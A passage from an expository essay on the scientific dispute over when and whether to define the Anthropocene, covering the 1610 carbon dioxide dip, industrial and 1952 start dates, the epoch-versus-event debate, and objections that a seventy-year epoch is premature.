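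Lewis and Maslin connect the dip to the exchange through the deaths that followed it. Between 54 and 61 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, but epidemics, war, enslavement and famine had reduced the population to about 6 million by 1650. Forest grew back on the abandoned fields. Lewis and Maslin multiply 50 million deaths by 1.3 hectares of farmland per person to get 65 million hectares. At 100 to 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare over a century, the regrowth would take up roughly 7 to 14 billion tonnes. Since it takes about 2.1 billion tonnes to change the atmosphere by 1 ppm, this would lower it by about 3 to 7 ppm, somewhat less than the dip. They suggest that less burning of land and a volcanic eruption in Peru in 1600 contributed to the rest.

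AWG members Zalasiewicz, Waters and colleagues replied in *Colonization of the Americas, Little Ice Age climate, and bomb-produced carbon* (2015) that carbon dioxide had varied between 260 and 285 ppm throughout the pre-industrial Holocene, so a dip of about 10 ppm might well be natural. The air in an ice core is also younger than the ice around it, because bubbles take a long time to seal, so a spike at one depth would have two ages that differ by decades or centuries. They also objected that the timing did not fit the proposed cause. The population of the Americas went on falling until about 1650, and new forest takes time to grow, so carbon dioxide should have kept falling until 1650 to 1680, but at Law Dome it was already recovering.

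Newer ice-core measurements have cast doubt on the dip. *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact* (King, Bauska and colleagues, 2024) reports carbon dioxide measurements at 31 depths in a core from Skytrain Ice Rise, in West Antarctica, covering 1454 to 1688. Carbon dioxide fell gradually in this record, by 8.0 ppm over 157 years, compared with 9.9 ppm over 84 years in the Law Dome record. Another detailed core, from the West Antarctic Ice Sheet (WAIS) Divide, also shows a gradual decline.

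King and colleagues tested whether the WAIS Divide and Skytrain cores could have missed a real dip. Air keeps mixing in packed snow until the bubbles close, so each layer of ice contains air from several years, roughly 8 at Law Dome, 19 at WAIS Divide and 27 at Skytrain. They smoothed the Law Dome record by the amounts expected at the other two sites, and the dip remained. Smoothing strong enough to remove the dip, when applied to methane, also flattened swings that the two cores do preserve. They conclude that a few of the Law Dome measurements are most likely wrong, perhaps because of how the ice was stored. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and call for new measurements of Law Dome ice.

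The same results make the proposed cause more plausible. King and colleagues' combined record from the three cores shows carbon dioxide falling by about 0.5 ppm per decade to a minimum around 1673, within the period when the AWG members had said depopulation should produce one. This rate also fits models in which people abandoned a great deal of farmland. But those models use the KK10 reconstruction, with an average of 7 hectares of land per person, over five times the figure Lewis and Maslin used. Models based on HYDE, with half a hectare per person, produce almost no change. King and colleagues leave open how much of the decline was natural.

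The arrival of Europeans in the Americas may thus have lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide after all, but the decline lasted about 140 years, which is too gradual to single out 1610 as a start date. The spread of maize has the same defect as a marker.

### The main cause: coal and steam

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious choice if the new epoch should begin with whatever set off the present changes. Steffen, Crutzen and McNeill (2007) put the start around 1800 and single out the enormous expansion in fossil fuel use. They use carbon dioxide as their indicator, which rose from a pre-industrial 270 to 275 ppm to about 310 ppm by 1950. That rise is much larger than the dip of 1610, and hardly anyone disputes that people caused it.

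The industrial-era rise in carbon dioxide has no sharp beginning. It averages about 2.5 ppm per decade over a century and a half, and was slower at first because coal use spread slowly from north-west Europe. Lewis and Maslin found no other suitable industrial marker. The dates for fly ash vary by about 200 years from one region to another. Lead from vehicle fuel peaks anywhere from 1940 to after 1980. Metal pollution starts too early, with mercury in the Peruvian Andes about 3,400 years ago and traces of Roman copper smelting in Greenland ice. The first geologists to examine the question, in 2008, suggested using either the year 1800 or the layer from the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora. That layer would have been easy to find around the world, but the eruption had nothing to do with industry.

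The rules permit a boundary defined by a round number of years, but Lewis and Maslin ask how a committee would then choose 1800 over 1850 or 1900. James Watt's steam engine does not help with that choice, because sources date it differently. Crutzen and Stoermer, who took their symbolic date from the engine, put it in 1784, while the AWG members say in their reply that he patented it in 1776.

Looking for a main cause at all is also a problem, because each cause has earlier causes. Lewis and Maslin cite historians who argue that Europe could industrialise only because the Americas supplied it with cheap land, goods and markets. If this is right, the search for the cause of the Great Acceleration leads back past Watt's steam engine to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, and there is no geological reason to stop at either.

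### Global scale: the middle of the twentieth century

When the SQS set up the AWG in 2009, it asked the group to assess a time unit in which "human modification of natural systems has become predominant". Zalasiewicz and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from merely local or regional influence, and from the broader meanings that archaeologists and others give to "Anthropocene". *Disputed start dates for Anthropocene* (2015), a letter to *Nature* by Zalasiewicz and 23 co-authors, added that the signs of human activity should be unambiguous, widespread and essentially permanent. By these standards, the beginnings of farming and steam power come too early, because their effects had not yet reached most of the world.

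This still leaves several dates within twenty years of each other. The first nuclear explosion, in 1945, is a clear historical event, but fallout became significant worldwide only in 1952, the year the AWG chose.

Lewis and Maslin's second choice was 1964, the peak of bomb-produced radiocarbon in the rings of a pine tree near Kraków. They preferred a peak to a first appearance because the first detectable trace depends on how sensitive the instruments are, and because that trace will fade sooner than the peak as the carbon decays. AWG members replied that geologists normally place a boundary where a chemical signal begins, so that the whole signal falls inside the new unit. They also noted that the peak arrives one to two years later in the Southern Hemisphere, that the oceans dilute it, and that a living tree may not count as geological material. By 1964, the Great Acceleration had been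 under way for more than a decade.

They conceded that after about 50,000 years, only the peak of the radiocarbon signal will still be recognisable. The start of the signal is more useful to geologists working now, but the peak would be more useful to geologists in the distant future. The layers provide no basis for choosing which group the boundary should serve.

The most serious objection to any mid-century date is how much earlier human change it leaves out. Carbon dioxide had risen by 35 to 40 ppm by 1950, roughly four times the size of the disputed dip of 1610. Stephens and colleagues say their survey challenges the idea that large-scale human change is mostly recent. AWG members can answer that the boundary marks when human influence became predominant, and that the earlier changes belong to the Holocene. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept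 predominance as the criterion.

| Proposed start | What it treats as essential | Marker and size | Synchronous? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 5,000 years ago | First influence on the atmosphere | Rises of 20–25 ppm in carbon dioxide and 100 ppb in methane | The gases are, but farming is not | The causes may be natural, and secondary markers do not line up |
| 1610 | Irreversible exchange of species | Carbon dioxide dip of 7–10 ppm | Yes, if the dip is real | Two other detailed ice cores show a gradual decline |
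| About 1784 to 1800 | Main cause of later change | Carbon dioxide rise of 35–40 ppm by 1950 | Yes, but too gradual to give a level | No sharp beginning |
| 1945 | Global scale | First nuclear explosion | No | Its fallout was not significant worldwide |
| 1952 | Global scale | Sevenfold rise in plutonium in one year at Crawford Lake | Yes, to within about a year | Leaves out thousands of years of earlier change |
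| 1964 | Global scale | Peak in radiocarbon | To within one or two years | Comes over a decade after the surge began |

### Can the criterion come first?

The requirement for a sharp, worldwide marker is arguably the most neutral criterion, because geologists adopted it long before anyone argued about the Anthropocene. It rules out the spread of farming and the steam engine, but when Lewis and Maslin applied it, both 1610 and 1964 remained. They leaned towards 1610 for two reasons unrelated to the sharpness of the marker: the movement of species was permanent, and the date was closer to Crutzen and Stoermer's.

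They also acknowledged that the choice of date affects how people understand the present. An early start might make global environmental change seem normal, while a start in the Industrial Revolution might help to assign responsibility for emissions to particular countries. They associated 1610 with colonialism and global trade, and 1964 with a destructive technology that governments then brought under control by treaty. The AWG members rejected this reading of 1964 as historically wrong, since on some accounts the nuclear powers signed the treaty because they no longer needed to test in the open air. The AWG members wanted the boundary "pragmatically and dispassionately chosen", based on whatever best separates the layers. That approach protects the choice from politics better than choosing a story would, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want a human epoch.

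Still, some proposals appear to have started from a criterion rather than a date. Ruddiman took Crutzen and Stoermer's own test, a human effect on greenhouse gases, and arrived at a date thousands of years earlier than theirs. If he is right about the gases, anyone who accepts that test has to move the date. The AWG has a similar defence, because the SQS wrote "predominant" into the AWG's task in 2009, when the leading geological proposal was still 1800, so nobody could have chosen the word to produce 1952.

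"Predominant" is a weak criterion because the SQS attached no number to it. It might have meant that people move more sediment than natural processes do, or that they have pushed carbon dioxide outside its range since the last ice age, 260 to 285 ppm. Either would have been a reasonable test in 2009. But carbon dioxide had left that range well before 1950, so the second test would have ruled out the AWG's date. A criterion can be written independently of any date and still be vague enough that the choice of date determines how it is interpreted.

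## Epoch or event: whether a turning point needs a single date

People who argued for 1610, 1800 or 1952 all assumed that the Anthropocene had a start date. In *A practical solution*, Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues (2021) instead proposed that geologists treat it as an event, an informal category that needs no official boundary and no vote. The group of eleven included Ruddiman and Maslin, who had both argued for dates much earlier than 1952, and Walker, who had led the work on the base of the Holocene.

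### The rise of oxygen

An epoch is the interval between two synchronous boundaries, and it includes everything that happened on Earth in that time, related or not. An event is "a happening, not an interval", a phrase that *Epochs, events and episodes* (Waters, Williams and colleagues, 2022) quotes from the 1994 edition of the *International Stratigraphic Guide*. An event includes whatever was part of a particular change, wherever and whenever it occurred. Events have no rank on the official time scale and no fixed limits.

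The model for the Anthropocene Event is the Great Oxidation Event. For roughly the first half of the Earth's history, the air held almost no free oxygen. Then oxygen from photosynthesising microbes began to build up. Sulphur isotopes in ancient rocks show that oxygen appeared in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, vanished and returned several times, and stayed for good from about 2.22 billion years ago. The transformation took more than 300 million years and included four glaciations, three of them global. Grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen destroys, disappeared from sediments on land. New oxide minerals doubled the number of mineral species on land to about 4,000.

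Geologists study all this without an agreed start date, and no formal boundary coincides with it. The nearest boundary, between the Archean and Proterozoic eons, is set at a round number, 2.5 billion years ago. Some geologists want to define it instead by a point in the rocks at about 2.45 billion years, and one marker they are considering is the first of the global glaciations. So a long transformation with no agreed date can contain shorter changes that could serve as boundaries.

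### The case for an event

The argument that Gibbard and his co-authors developed between 2021 and 2024 has four steps:

1. People changed the planet at different times in different places.
2. An epoch has to begin everywhere at the same time.
3. A base at 1952 would therefore leave early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the first century and a half of industry outside the Anthropocene, although the present changes grew out of them.
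4. An event can include all of these, at whatever dates they happened, so "event" describes the Anthropocene better.

Gibbard, Walker and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* that a fixed start fails to account for the staggered nature of human impacts. *The Anthropocene is a prospective epoch/series, not a geological event* (Head, Zalasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) quotes the definition of this event, which covers the combined effects of human activities that are transforming the Earth system and leaving a substantial record in sediment and disturbed ground. The definition is broad enough to include social history, such as urbanisation, colonial violence and capitalist production.

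Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, but they show only that the whole history of human impact cannot be an epoch. The AWG never claimed otherwise. It wanted an epoch only for the time since the post-war surge. The conclusion that *the Anthropocene* is an event also requires the premise that the word should cover the whole history.

Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *The Anthropocene serves science better as an event, rather than an epoch*, defend this missing premise. They write that most people who use the word mean a time when human activities play a significant part in Earth systems, and that many would be surprised to learn that geologists had voted to make it mean "since the 1950s". They add that geologists do not "own" the Anthropocene. Their one-page letter gives no evidence of how people use the word, but people in other disciplines have complained about the AWG's definition.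 Koster, Gibbard and Maslin (2024), in *The Anthropocene Event as a Cultural Zeitgeist in the Earth-Human Ecosystem*, quote the ecologist Chris Thomas, who says many people in the humanities think it absurd to tie the idea of a human-altered planet to one year and one lake.

### The working group's reply

AWG members concentrated on the third step. Head and colleagues point out that every boundary on the time scale cuts through something that was already going on. Their example is a temple staircase at Urkesh, an ancient city in what is now northern Syria. Builders worked on it in about 2700 BCE, again in about 2400 BCE, and finally in 1500 BCE. The Meghalayan Age begins in about 2250 BCE, so the staircase belongs to two geological ages, which has caused archaeologists no problems. At the end of the Permian, volcanoes gave off greenhouse gases for many thousands of years and the effects on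 climate and life lasted hundreds of thousands, so no boundary could have put all of the causes and effects on the same side.

An epoch can have a start date even though earlier events led up to it. *The meaning of the Anthropocene* (Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) notes that the base of the Holocene comes near the end of a long thaw that began some 8,000 years earlier, and that the causes of an epoch necessarily come before it.

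This answers the fear that a boundary at 1952 would hide the earlier changes, since historians could go on studying both sides of it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the word "Anthropocene". The name "Meghalayan" was new when geologists defined it in 2018, whereas thousands of people in other fields had been writing about the Anthropocene for years before the AWG submitted its proposal.

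The AWG's members also argued that the mid-century change was of a different order from anything before it. According to Waters and colleagues, carbon dioxide has risen since then about 100 times faster than it did at the start of the Holocene. The amount of sediment moving around the planet has more than quadrupled since 1950. Gibbard's group had illustrated its event with a schematic chart of gently sloping trends. Head and his co-authors plotted comparable trends from measurements, and the lines were nearly vertical.

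They also objected to the word "event". The geologist Derek Ager introduced "event stratigraphy" in 1973 as a way of matching layers by brief happenings, such as a sudden rise in sea level, which leave traces of the same age even where the age of a rock type varies from place to place. A volcanic ashfall is an event in this sense, but fifty thousand years of human history is too long to be one. Waters and colleagues would call anything that long an "episode", a term two research teams had already applied to the Great Oxidation Event. They suggest an Anthropogenic Modification Episode, at least 50,000 years long, for all geologically significant human changes. Within it they place a Great Acceleration Event Array, the cluster of mid-twentieth-century signals that would mark the base of the epoch.

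This is a weak reason for rejecting the event. Waters and colleagues describe their own scheme as new, and they acknowledge that "event" has never been rigorously defined and that there is no sharp line between events and episodes. Their scheme is close to what Gibbard's group wanted but has a different name.

Finally, Head and colleagues worried that people would misunderstand one another, because the timing and extent of an event without a boundary will vary between disciplines and even between researchers. They compare the event to the Renaissance, which reached different parts of Europe at different times, and the epoch to the fifteenth century. Historians need both terms, and using one word for both would cause confusion. Head and colleagues therefore want the event to have a different name, without the ending "-cene", which geologists have reserved for epochs since Charles Lyell began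 the practice in 1833. Edwards and colleagues agree that the two concepts are complementary, but think the event should be the one called the Anthropocene.

Paul Crutzen's intentions don't settle who should get the term "Anthropocene". He proposed an epoch, which favours the Anthropocene Working Group (AWG), but he dated its start to the eighteenth century. In 2003 he agreed that a mid-twentieth-century start might be equally valid.

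### The rejoinder of 2024

Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues answered these criticisms in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*, a few months after the SQS had rejected the epoch. AWG members kept describing the event as an interval of some 50,000 years. Edgeworth's group replied that it is a physical transformation, not an interval, and that it goes on whether or not anyone marks it on a chart. They use "event" in this broad sense, not in Ager's. In their account, the Great Acceleration is the latest and strongest intensification of the event, so recognising the event does not play down the Great Acceleration's importance. The question of when the Anthropocene starts then becomes "largely irrelevant", like asking when the English language began, because English has several plausible beginnings and no first day.

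They accuse the epoch's supporters of a "category mistake", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing as if it belonged to a different kind. A line on a time chart is sharp because people draw it that way, and they argue that the AWG treated the change itself as equally sharp.

The accusation is only partly fair. The AWG's papers mostly present the boundary as a practical choice, and they describe dozens of signals that turned upwards in different years. But Waters and colleagues also call the modification of the planet essentially instantaneous in geological time. That description is accurate to the nearest thousand years but not to the nearest year, and the AWG was proposing a specific year, day and minute.

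The comparison with English is a good one, but it allows more dating than Edgeworth and colleagues want. Linguists cannot name the first day of English, but they can say that nobody spoke it in 1000 BCE and many people did in 1000 CE, so even a vague beginning rules out many dates. Edgeworth and colleagues decline to say how far back an analysis should go because they think a limit would restrict research. Under their definition, an activity counts if it helped to transform the Earth system. But they also hold that small local effects accumulate into global ones, so it is hard to name any human activity that wouldn't count.

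### Slow starts, late arrivals and unfinished changes

Most of the signals in the AWG's evidence began faintly and sped up later. Waters and colleagues give dates for both stages, of which these are a selection:

| Signal | First change | Marked acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Plants carried to new regions | – | 1810 |
| Sulphur | 1900 | 1934 |
| Lead | 1000 BCE, then 1880 | 1950 |
| Fly ash | mid-19th century | 1950 |
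| Mercury | 1550 | 1850, then 1950 |
| Plutonium | 1945 | 1952–53 |
| Carbon dioxide | perhaps 6000 BCE, then 1770 | 1955 |
| Methane | 3000 BCE, then about 1750 | 1850, then 1955 |
| Nitrates | 1903 | 1960 |
| Copper | 500 BCE, then 1770 | mid-1960s |
| Oxygen isotopes (a climate signal) | 1850 | 1979 |

The first changes are scattered over eight thousand years, while most of the accelerations fall within about fifteen years of 1950. This clustering is good evidence that something happened in the mid-twentieth century and the best argument for putting a boundary there, but it does not show that everything reached a turning point in 1952.

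Even for a single signal, the turning point can depend on how one measures the change. Carbon dioxide rose by about 0.003 ppm a year in the millennia before industry, about 0.19 ppm a year between 1800 and 1950, and about 1.2 ppm a year between 1950 and 2000. The rate went up some sixty-fold with industrialisation and only about sixfold after 1950, which puts the break around 1800. In absolute terms, however, the later increase in the rate was more than five times as large as the earlier one, which puts the break around 1950. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage every year has no turning point at all, and the place where its graph seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the axes.

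Geologists have set boundaries before for changes that began slowly. About 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed the planet. A smaller release came first, and some sea-floor foraminifera, which are single-celled organisms, began to die out 20,000 to 30,000 years before the main extinction. Geologists still put the base of the Eocene very near the start of the main carbon signal, which took 3,000 to 5,000 years to develop. The earlier changes didn't prevent them from setting a boundary there, because the main change was much sharper.

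Edgeworth and colleagues respond with the history of dams. The United States built the Hoover and Grand Coulee dams in the 1930s, before the Great Acceleration, and the world already had hundreds of thousands of smaller dams by the early 1900s. The giant dams continued an old practice. "Intensification" describes this well, but the term covers both a village millpond and the Grand Coulee, so it does not help decide when dams began to matter at a planetary scale.

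The event is the better tool for a change that reaches different regions centuries or millennia apart. Large mammals, for instance, died out at different times on different continents, and mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 3,700 years ago. Waters and colleagues observe that geologists defined the Holocene even though the onset of such human impacts was spread over more than three times its length. But geologists defined it by a different change, the warming in Greenland, so its boundary does not show when large animals died out in any particular place. The same reasoning applies to the spread of farming.

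Edgeworth and colleagues argue that because the transformation is still under way, nobody can tell whether it will turn out to be on the scale of an epoch, a period or something else. The history of oxygen supports their argument. After oxygen first appeared in the air, it vanished and came back repeatedly over the next 180 million years. An observer who announced a new age when it first appeared would have been right in the end, but nothing in the air at the time could have shown that.

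Zalasiewicz and colleagues reply that some of the present changes, especially extinctions, are already irreversible. They also note that when Crutzen made his proposal in 2000, the planet had warmed by only about 0.5 °C and was still within the range of the Holocene, and that it is now hotter than at any time in that epoch. The forecast implied by the name has held up so far. Still, the date is more secure than the rank, because later events can't change the year in which the plutonium reached the mud, but they will partly determine how big a unit that layer ought to begin.

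### What each choice allows

A boundary lets researchers in different places compare the same stretch of time. Researchers in Poland and Japan can each find the plutonium rise and measure what lies above and below it. Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues, in *The Anthropocene within the Geological Time Scale*, add that long-term monitoring stations are sparse, while recent sediment is almost everywhere and records things the stations do not routinely measure. The benefit for human history is much smaller. Head and colleagues say that geological boundaries do not cause problems for archaeologists, because they work in calendar years, and by the same reasoning archaeologists hardly need a new one.

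Law seems to favour the epoch more clearly, because a rule needs a date on which to take effect, and an intensification does not provide one. Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues suggest that an agreed day and time would be convenient in legal contexts. A geological boundary might lend authority to a legal date, but lawyers can choose dates without one. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, measures cuts in emissions against 1990, a year with no geological standing.

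A single date is easy for students to remember, but they may wrongly take 1952 as the year people began to change the planet. The Deutsches Museum in Munich ran a large exhibition on the Anthropocene from December 2014 to September 2016. It covered farming, trade, transport and industry, but Koster and colleagues note with some surprise that it left out stratigraphy. The public can evidently learn about the subject without a golden spike. But if a teacher begins with the first farmers, students may see the post-war surge as just one more step.

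The main advantage of treating the Anthropocene as an event is that it draws attention to causes, including who cleared the forests, who colonised whom and who burned the coal. The AWG's epoch would mark the planet's response, and Head and colleagues say it would be just as significant if something other than people had caused it. Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues see this as a division of labour, in which physical scientists measure the response and scholars in the humanities and social sciences explain the societies behind it. Scholars could still study causes under this arrangement, but most of those causes would fall before the Anthropocene, and Gibbard's group objected to that.

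Neither the epoch nor the event has official standing. Koster and colleagues claim that the rejection of the epoch made the event the de facto definition, but the committees voted only on the epoch and adopted nothing in its place. Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues recommend that people keep using the mid-century as a "quasi-formal boundary". AGU's *Commentaries and the importance of the Anthropocene* (2025) lists new articles on both sides. In *The Anthropocene as Earth’s natural to unnatural history transition* (2026), Koster, Gibbard and Gibling still date the start of the human alteration of the planet to the late Pleistocene. They describe this alteration and the rise of oxygen as the two events that bracket the evolution of life.

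## Whether seventy years is enough to declare an epoch

A geologist can accept that the Anthropocene should be an epoch and that 1952 is the best date for its base, and still vote against the proposal because it is too soon. Four separate objections lie behind that judgment: seventy years is too short for an epoch, the layers are too thin, geologists would have little use for the unit, and nobody yet knows how the change will turn out. Answering one of these objections often does not answer the others.

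### Seventy years against millions

Finney and Edwards objected in 2016 that the new unit would so far span about one human lifetime. *Unwanted epoch* (2021), a reader's letter in *Geoscientist*, gives the lengths of earlier epochs for comparison: 17.7 million years for the Miocene, 2.75 million for the Pliocene and 2.57 million for the Pleistocene. Turner, Waters and colleagues (2024), who support the proposal, admit that many geologists find a seven-decade epoch hard to accept.

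The Holocene does not fit this series either. The Pleistocene lasted about 220 times as long as the Holocene has so far, while the Holocene was about 160 times as long as the proposed Anthropocene, which was 72 years old at the time of the vote. The proportional drop in length was therefore larger when geologists accepted the Holocene. The Quaternary also contains more than fifty warm phases between glaciations, and only the present one ranks as an epoch. The geologist van der Pluijm (2016) calls the Holocene a "garden-variety interglacial" and has suggested that the Anthropocene should follow the Pleistocene directly.

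Alasdair Skelton and Kevin Noone, who work on geochemistry and atmospheric chemistry, generalised this point in the journal *Earth's Future*. According to Stockholm University's summary, *The case for the Anthropocene Epoch is stronger* (2025), they argue that if geologists applied one consistent logic to all the epochs of the past 66 million years, they would have to either remove several from the chart or add the Anthropocene.

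This is a good argument against rejecting the Anthropocene on length alone. But a strict stratigrapher could restore consistency by demoting the Holocene, and a more relaxed one could keep it as an exception. Charles Lyell gave the Holocene's forerunner, the "Recent", special status in 1833 because people lived in it, and geologists have used some version of the unit ever since. Keeping one long-established exception is a poor reason to make a second.

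The ICS's criteria for a golden spike include no minimum length for the unit above it. In their reply to Finney and Edwards, Zalasiewicz and 25 co-authors argued that geologists should ask whether the layers are distinct and will last, not whether the interval is "long enough". McCarthy and three other AWG members made the same argument after the vote, in a 2025 commentary in *AGU Advances*. Sidik (2025) reports that they consider length irrelevant because the planet already works in an unprecedented way, and that they see the speed of the change as support for their case.

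The speed of the change shows that the planet left Holocene conditions abruptly, but not that the new conditions will last. A large volcanic eruption also changes the climate abruptly, and the effect fades within a few years. Every epoch was once seventy years old, but in the case of the Pliocene, geologists know what followed. The objection that seventy years is too short is therefore mostly an objection that nobody yet knows what will follow.

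A lower rank would have weakened the objection that seventy years is too short. The ending "-cene" is used for epochs, and *Is 'Anthropocene' a Suitable Chronostratigraphic Term?* (Luciano, 2022) cites a complaint by Walker and others that the choice of name had therefore decided the rank in advance. The AWG could have proposed its Crawfordian as a fourth age of the Holocene. That age would still have been much shorter than the Meghalayan, and the AWG would have had to give up its main claim, that the Holocene is over.

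It is hard to tell how much the proposed epoch's short length affected the 2024 vote. Damianos, in *Anthropocene angst*, reports that several members of the SQS acknowledged that the proposal was scientifically sound. *Response to Damianos*, which defends the AWG, infers that the voters had a minimum duration in mind before they looked at the evidence, but this is a guess about their motives. The environmental scientist Erle Ellis welcomed the result for a different reason. He thought such a recent and shallow base left out the deeper evidence of human change. Ellis had co-signed the reply to Finney and Edwards eight years earlier.

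### Thin layers

Finney and Edwards called the physical record of the Anthropocene "negligible". The published chemical traces of human impact came from layers a few tens of centimetres thick at most. They argued that in most lakes and seabeds, geologists would struggle to tell the top few centimetres from the Holocene sediment underneath, or settled mud from mud still moving. They excluded buildings, boreholes and ploughed soil because these are not strata, and landfill and mine waste because people heap them up. They saw much of the rest as a prediction about layers that might form one day.

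In *Making the case for a formal Anthropocene Epoch*, Zalasiewicz and colleagues (2017) conceded that the layers are often thin but pointed out that they extend over a very wide area and are rich in detail. By 2024 Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues could also list some thick ones:

- Dams have trapped about 3,200 billion tonnes of sediment, enough to cover California to a depth of five metres, and more than 95% of the world's reservoir capacity dates from after 1950.
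- The Rautenweg landfill in Vienna has grown up to 187 metres thick since 1960.
- In two boroughs of central London, a city two thousand years old, about 40% of the mass of the urban deposits has accumulated since 1950.

Finney and Edwards would exclude the landfill and the London rubble, but they can't so easily exclude the reservoir mud, because rivers carried it there and it settled in the ordinary way. So "negligible" was too strong even by their own rules. But the thickest deposits on the list are on land, where layers tend to erode, as Zalasiewicz and his 25 co-authors accept. Layers on the sea floor and on sinking coasts, such as large deltas, have the best chance of surviving.

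A centimetre of mud is thick enough for a boundary, which is only a point, but a unit also needs contents that a geologist can recognise well away from the boundary. The two sides agree on this more than their tone suggests. In *REPLY*, Finney and Edwards fully endorsed their opponents' statement that a unit is "defined by" its base and "characterized by" its content. Geologists can easily spot some of the Anthropocene's content in the field, such as plastic bottles or the shells of introduced species, but they have to send samples to a laboratory to identify much of the rest, including plutonium.

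### What geologists would do with it

The geological time scale exists to reconstruct a past that nobody recorded. Finney and Edwards pointed out that people have watched, measured and dated the changes since 1945 as they happened. Geologists use the calendar to date the eruption of Mount St Helens to 1980, and a unit of geological time would not improve that date.

AWG members replied that sediment covers places and substances that monitoring stations miss. They also expect the unit to be useful on maps. Ground that people have laid down since the mid-twentieth century often contains a lot of concrete, which affects how it bears a load. It may also hold toxic compounds that did not exist before, or buried plastic that keeps out water and oxygen. The Austrian Geological Survey already maps artificial deposits as its youngest units. This information is useful to an engineer planning a tunnel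 under Vienna, but a map-maker can convey it by writing "post-1950" in the key.

In *What Is at Stake in the Formalization of a Chronostratigraphic Unit?*, the philosopher Hernán Bobadilla distinguishes between giving a concept an explicit definition based on evidence and having an institution approve it. The AWG had given the Anthropocene such a definition by 2023, precise to the millimetre, and after the vote it lacked only institutional approval.

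Researchers can and do use definitions without official approval. In September 2026 a group that included Zalasiewicz proposed 1952 as a common reference point for research and policy, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

Approval would add stability. Without it, Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues fear confusion over the word "Anthropocene", and they also fear that "Holocene" will have to cover both a long stretch of stable climate and the upheaval that ended it. The Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) replies that a word can be popular and still not suit a formal unit. The fear about the Holocene is the better argument because it concerns the chart's accuracy, but it assumes that the upheaval has ended the Holocene.

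Finney and Edwards suspected that the proposed unit's real use was political. Supporters had told them that geologists ought to recognise human impact officially, if only to make governments and the public notice it. They asked whether that was a job for a stratigraphic commission, and gave two reasons for thinking the project was human-centred. First, land plants spread over the continents from the late Devonian to the early Permian and changed the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the air far more than people are likely to, yet nobody has campaigned for a unit to mark this. Second, a *New York Times* journalist had coined "Atomic Age" in 1946 for practically the same interval, so the older name should be used under the usual rule of priority.

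The example of plants is a fair warning against vanity but a weak precedent. Their spread took tens of millions of years and would be hard to fit to any single boundary, while the AWG based its argument on abrupt change.

Carlos Santana, a philosopher of science, does not object to mixing science with politics, but he doubts that declaring the epoch would work politically. In a 2019 post for OUPblog, he argues that climate scientists have announced their near-unanimous agreement many times without winning over the American public, and that few people know what stratigraphy is, let alone care what stratigraphers think. He writes that the Anthropocene "works better as a threat than a promise", since the label might backfire by making the damage sound final.

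Bobadilla replies that committed sceptics are the wrong audience, that formal recognition might reach people who are undecided or young, and that refusing it would also send a political signal. McCarthy and her co-authors agree on the last point, saying that ignoring data to protect the status quo is as political as changing the chart. Neither Bobadilla nor Santana has evidence about how people would react to a new line on the geological time scale, but Santana's guess that hardly anyone would react seems safer.

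### Santana's case for waiting

In *Waiting for the Anthropocene* (2019), Santana argued that geologists should put off formal recognition indefinitely. His main target was an argument about a future geologist. Someone who examines the layers of our time long after we are gone, the argument runs, will find a boundary there that deserves an epoch, so geologists may as well recognise it now. Santana thinks the future geologist might find something else:

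- a brief anomaly, because people managed to reduce their impact;
- a set of local catastrophes with no lasting global effect;
- the continuation of processes that were already under way in the Holocene.

Local catastrophes seem the least likely possibility, because fallout and carbon dioxide spread around the world and the 2026 synthesis that Eco News describes found the mid-century change in very different environments. Supporters of an epoch and supporters of an event disagree about whether the present continues the Holocene. The possibility of an anomaly is the new problem, and the hardest of the three for the AWG.

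If governments ended emissions, carbon dioxide fell back into its Holocene range and living things recovered, future geologists would have an excellent marker bed for the post-war boom but no reason to start an epoch there. *The Anthropocene: Foregone or premature conclusion?*, a comment in *EARTH* magazine, similarly distinguishes between noticing a signal and declaring that a "new normal" has replaced the Holocene for good.

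Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues insist that they define the Anthropocene only by layers that exist today. This is true of its base, but existing layers are not enough to justify ranking it as an epoch. They recognise this, because they also argue from climate models that the planet cannot return to its Holocene state in the geologically near future.

The philosophers Turner and Currie take Santana's argument in opposite directions in *The Future Geologist and the Anthropocene*. Derek Turner goes further than Santana.

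The sentence "World War I began in August 1914" is true now, but nobody could have said it in 1914, because the name implies a second world war, which had not happened. Turner, who takes the idea from the philosopher Arthur Danto, concludes that in 1914 there was no fact about whether the sentence was true. Similarly, whether a few animals stranded on an island have founded a new species depends on what happens to their descendants. There may also be no fact yet about whether an epoch has begun.

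This doesn't affect most of the evidence, because only the rank depends on what happens later. A reporter in August 1914 could truthfully say that the great powers of Europe were at war.

Adrian Currie, Turner's co-author, sees less difference between the present and the distant past. He argues that geologists keep revising old divisions as their knowledge and interests change, so every division is a bet on the future. If the Anthropocene fails, the ICS can cancel it. Bobadilla adds that the ICS has never been very consistent. Some of its subcommissions use ranks that others don't, and they choose their markers by different criteria, so a proposal that breaks the pattern is not automatically a bad one. This is a sound reply to a demand for consistency, but it doesn't settle whether the change will last, and Bobadilla does not claim that the ICS should have approved the epoch.

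### Judging from 1950, 1975 and 2025

How much people could know about the outcome has changed a great deal over the seventy years. Three hypothetical observers might each ask whether the mid-century change is permanent.

| Evidence | 1950 | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | No measurements yet at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 16 years of measurements there | 66 years of measurements, and ice cores that cover the Holocene |
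| Methane in the air | No measurements there | No measurements there | 41 years of measurements |
| Plutonium in lake mud | Faint traces | The rise of 1952 and the peak of 1963 | The same layers, dated to the year |
| Oxygen isotopes, a climate signal | Slow change since 1850 | Sharp change still four years away | Sharp change since 1979 |

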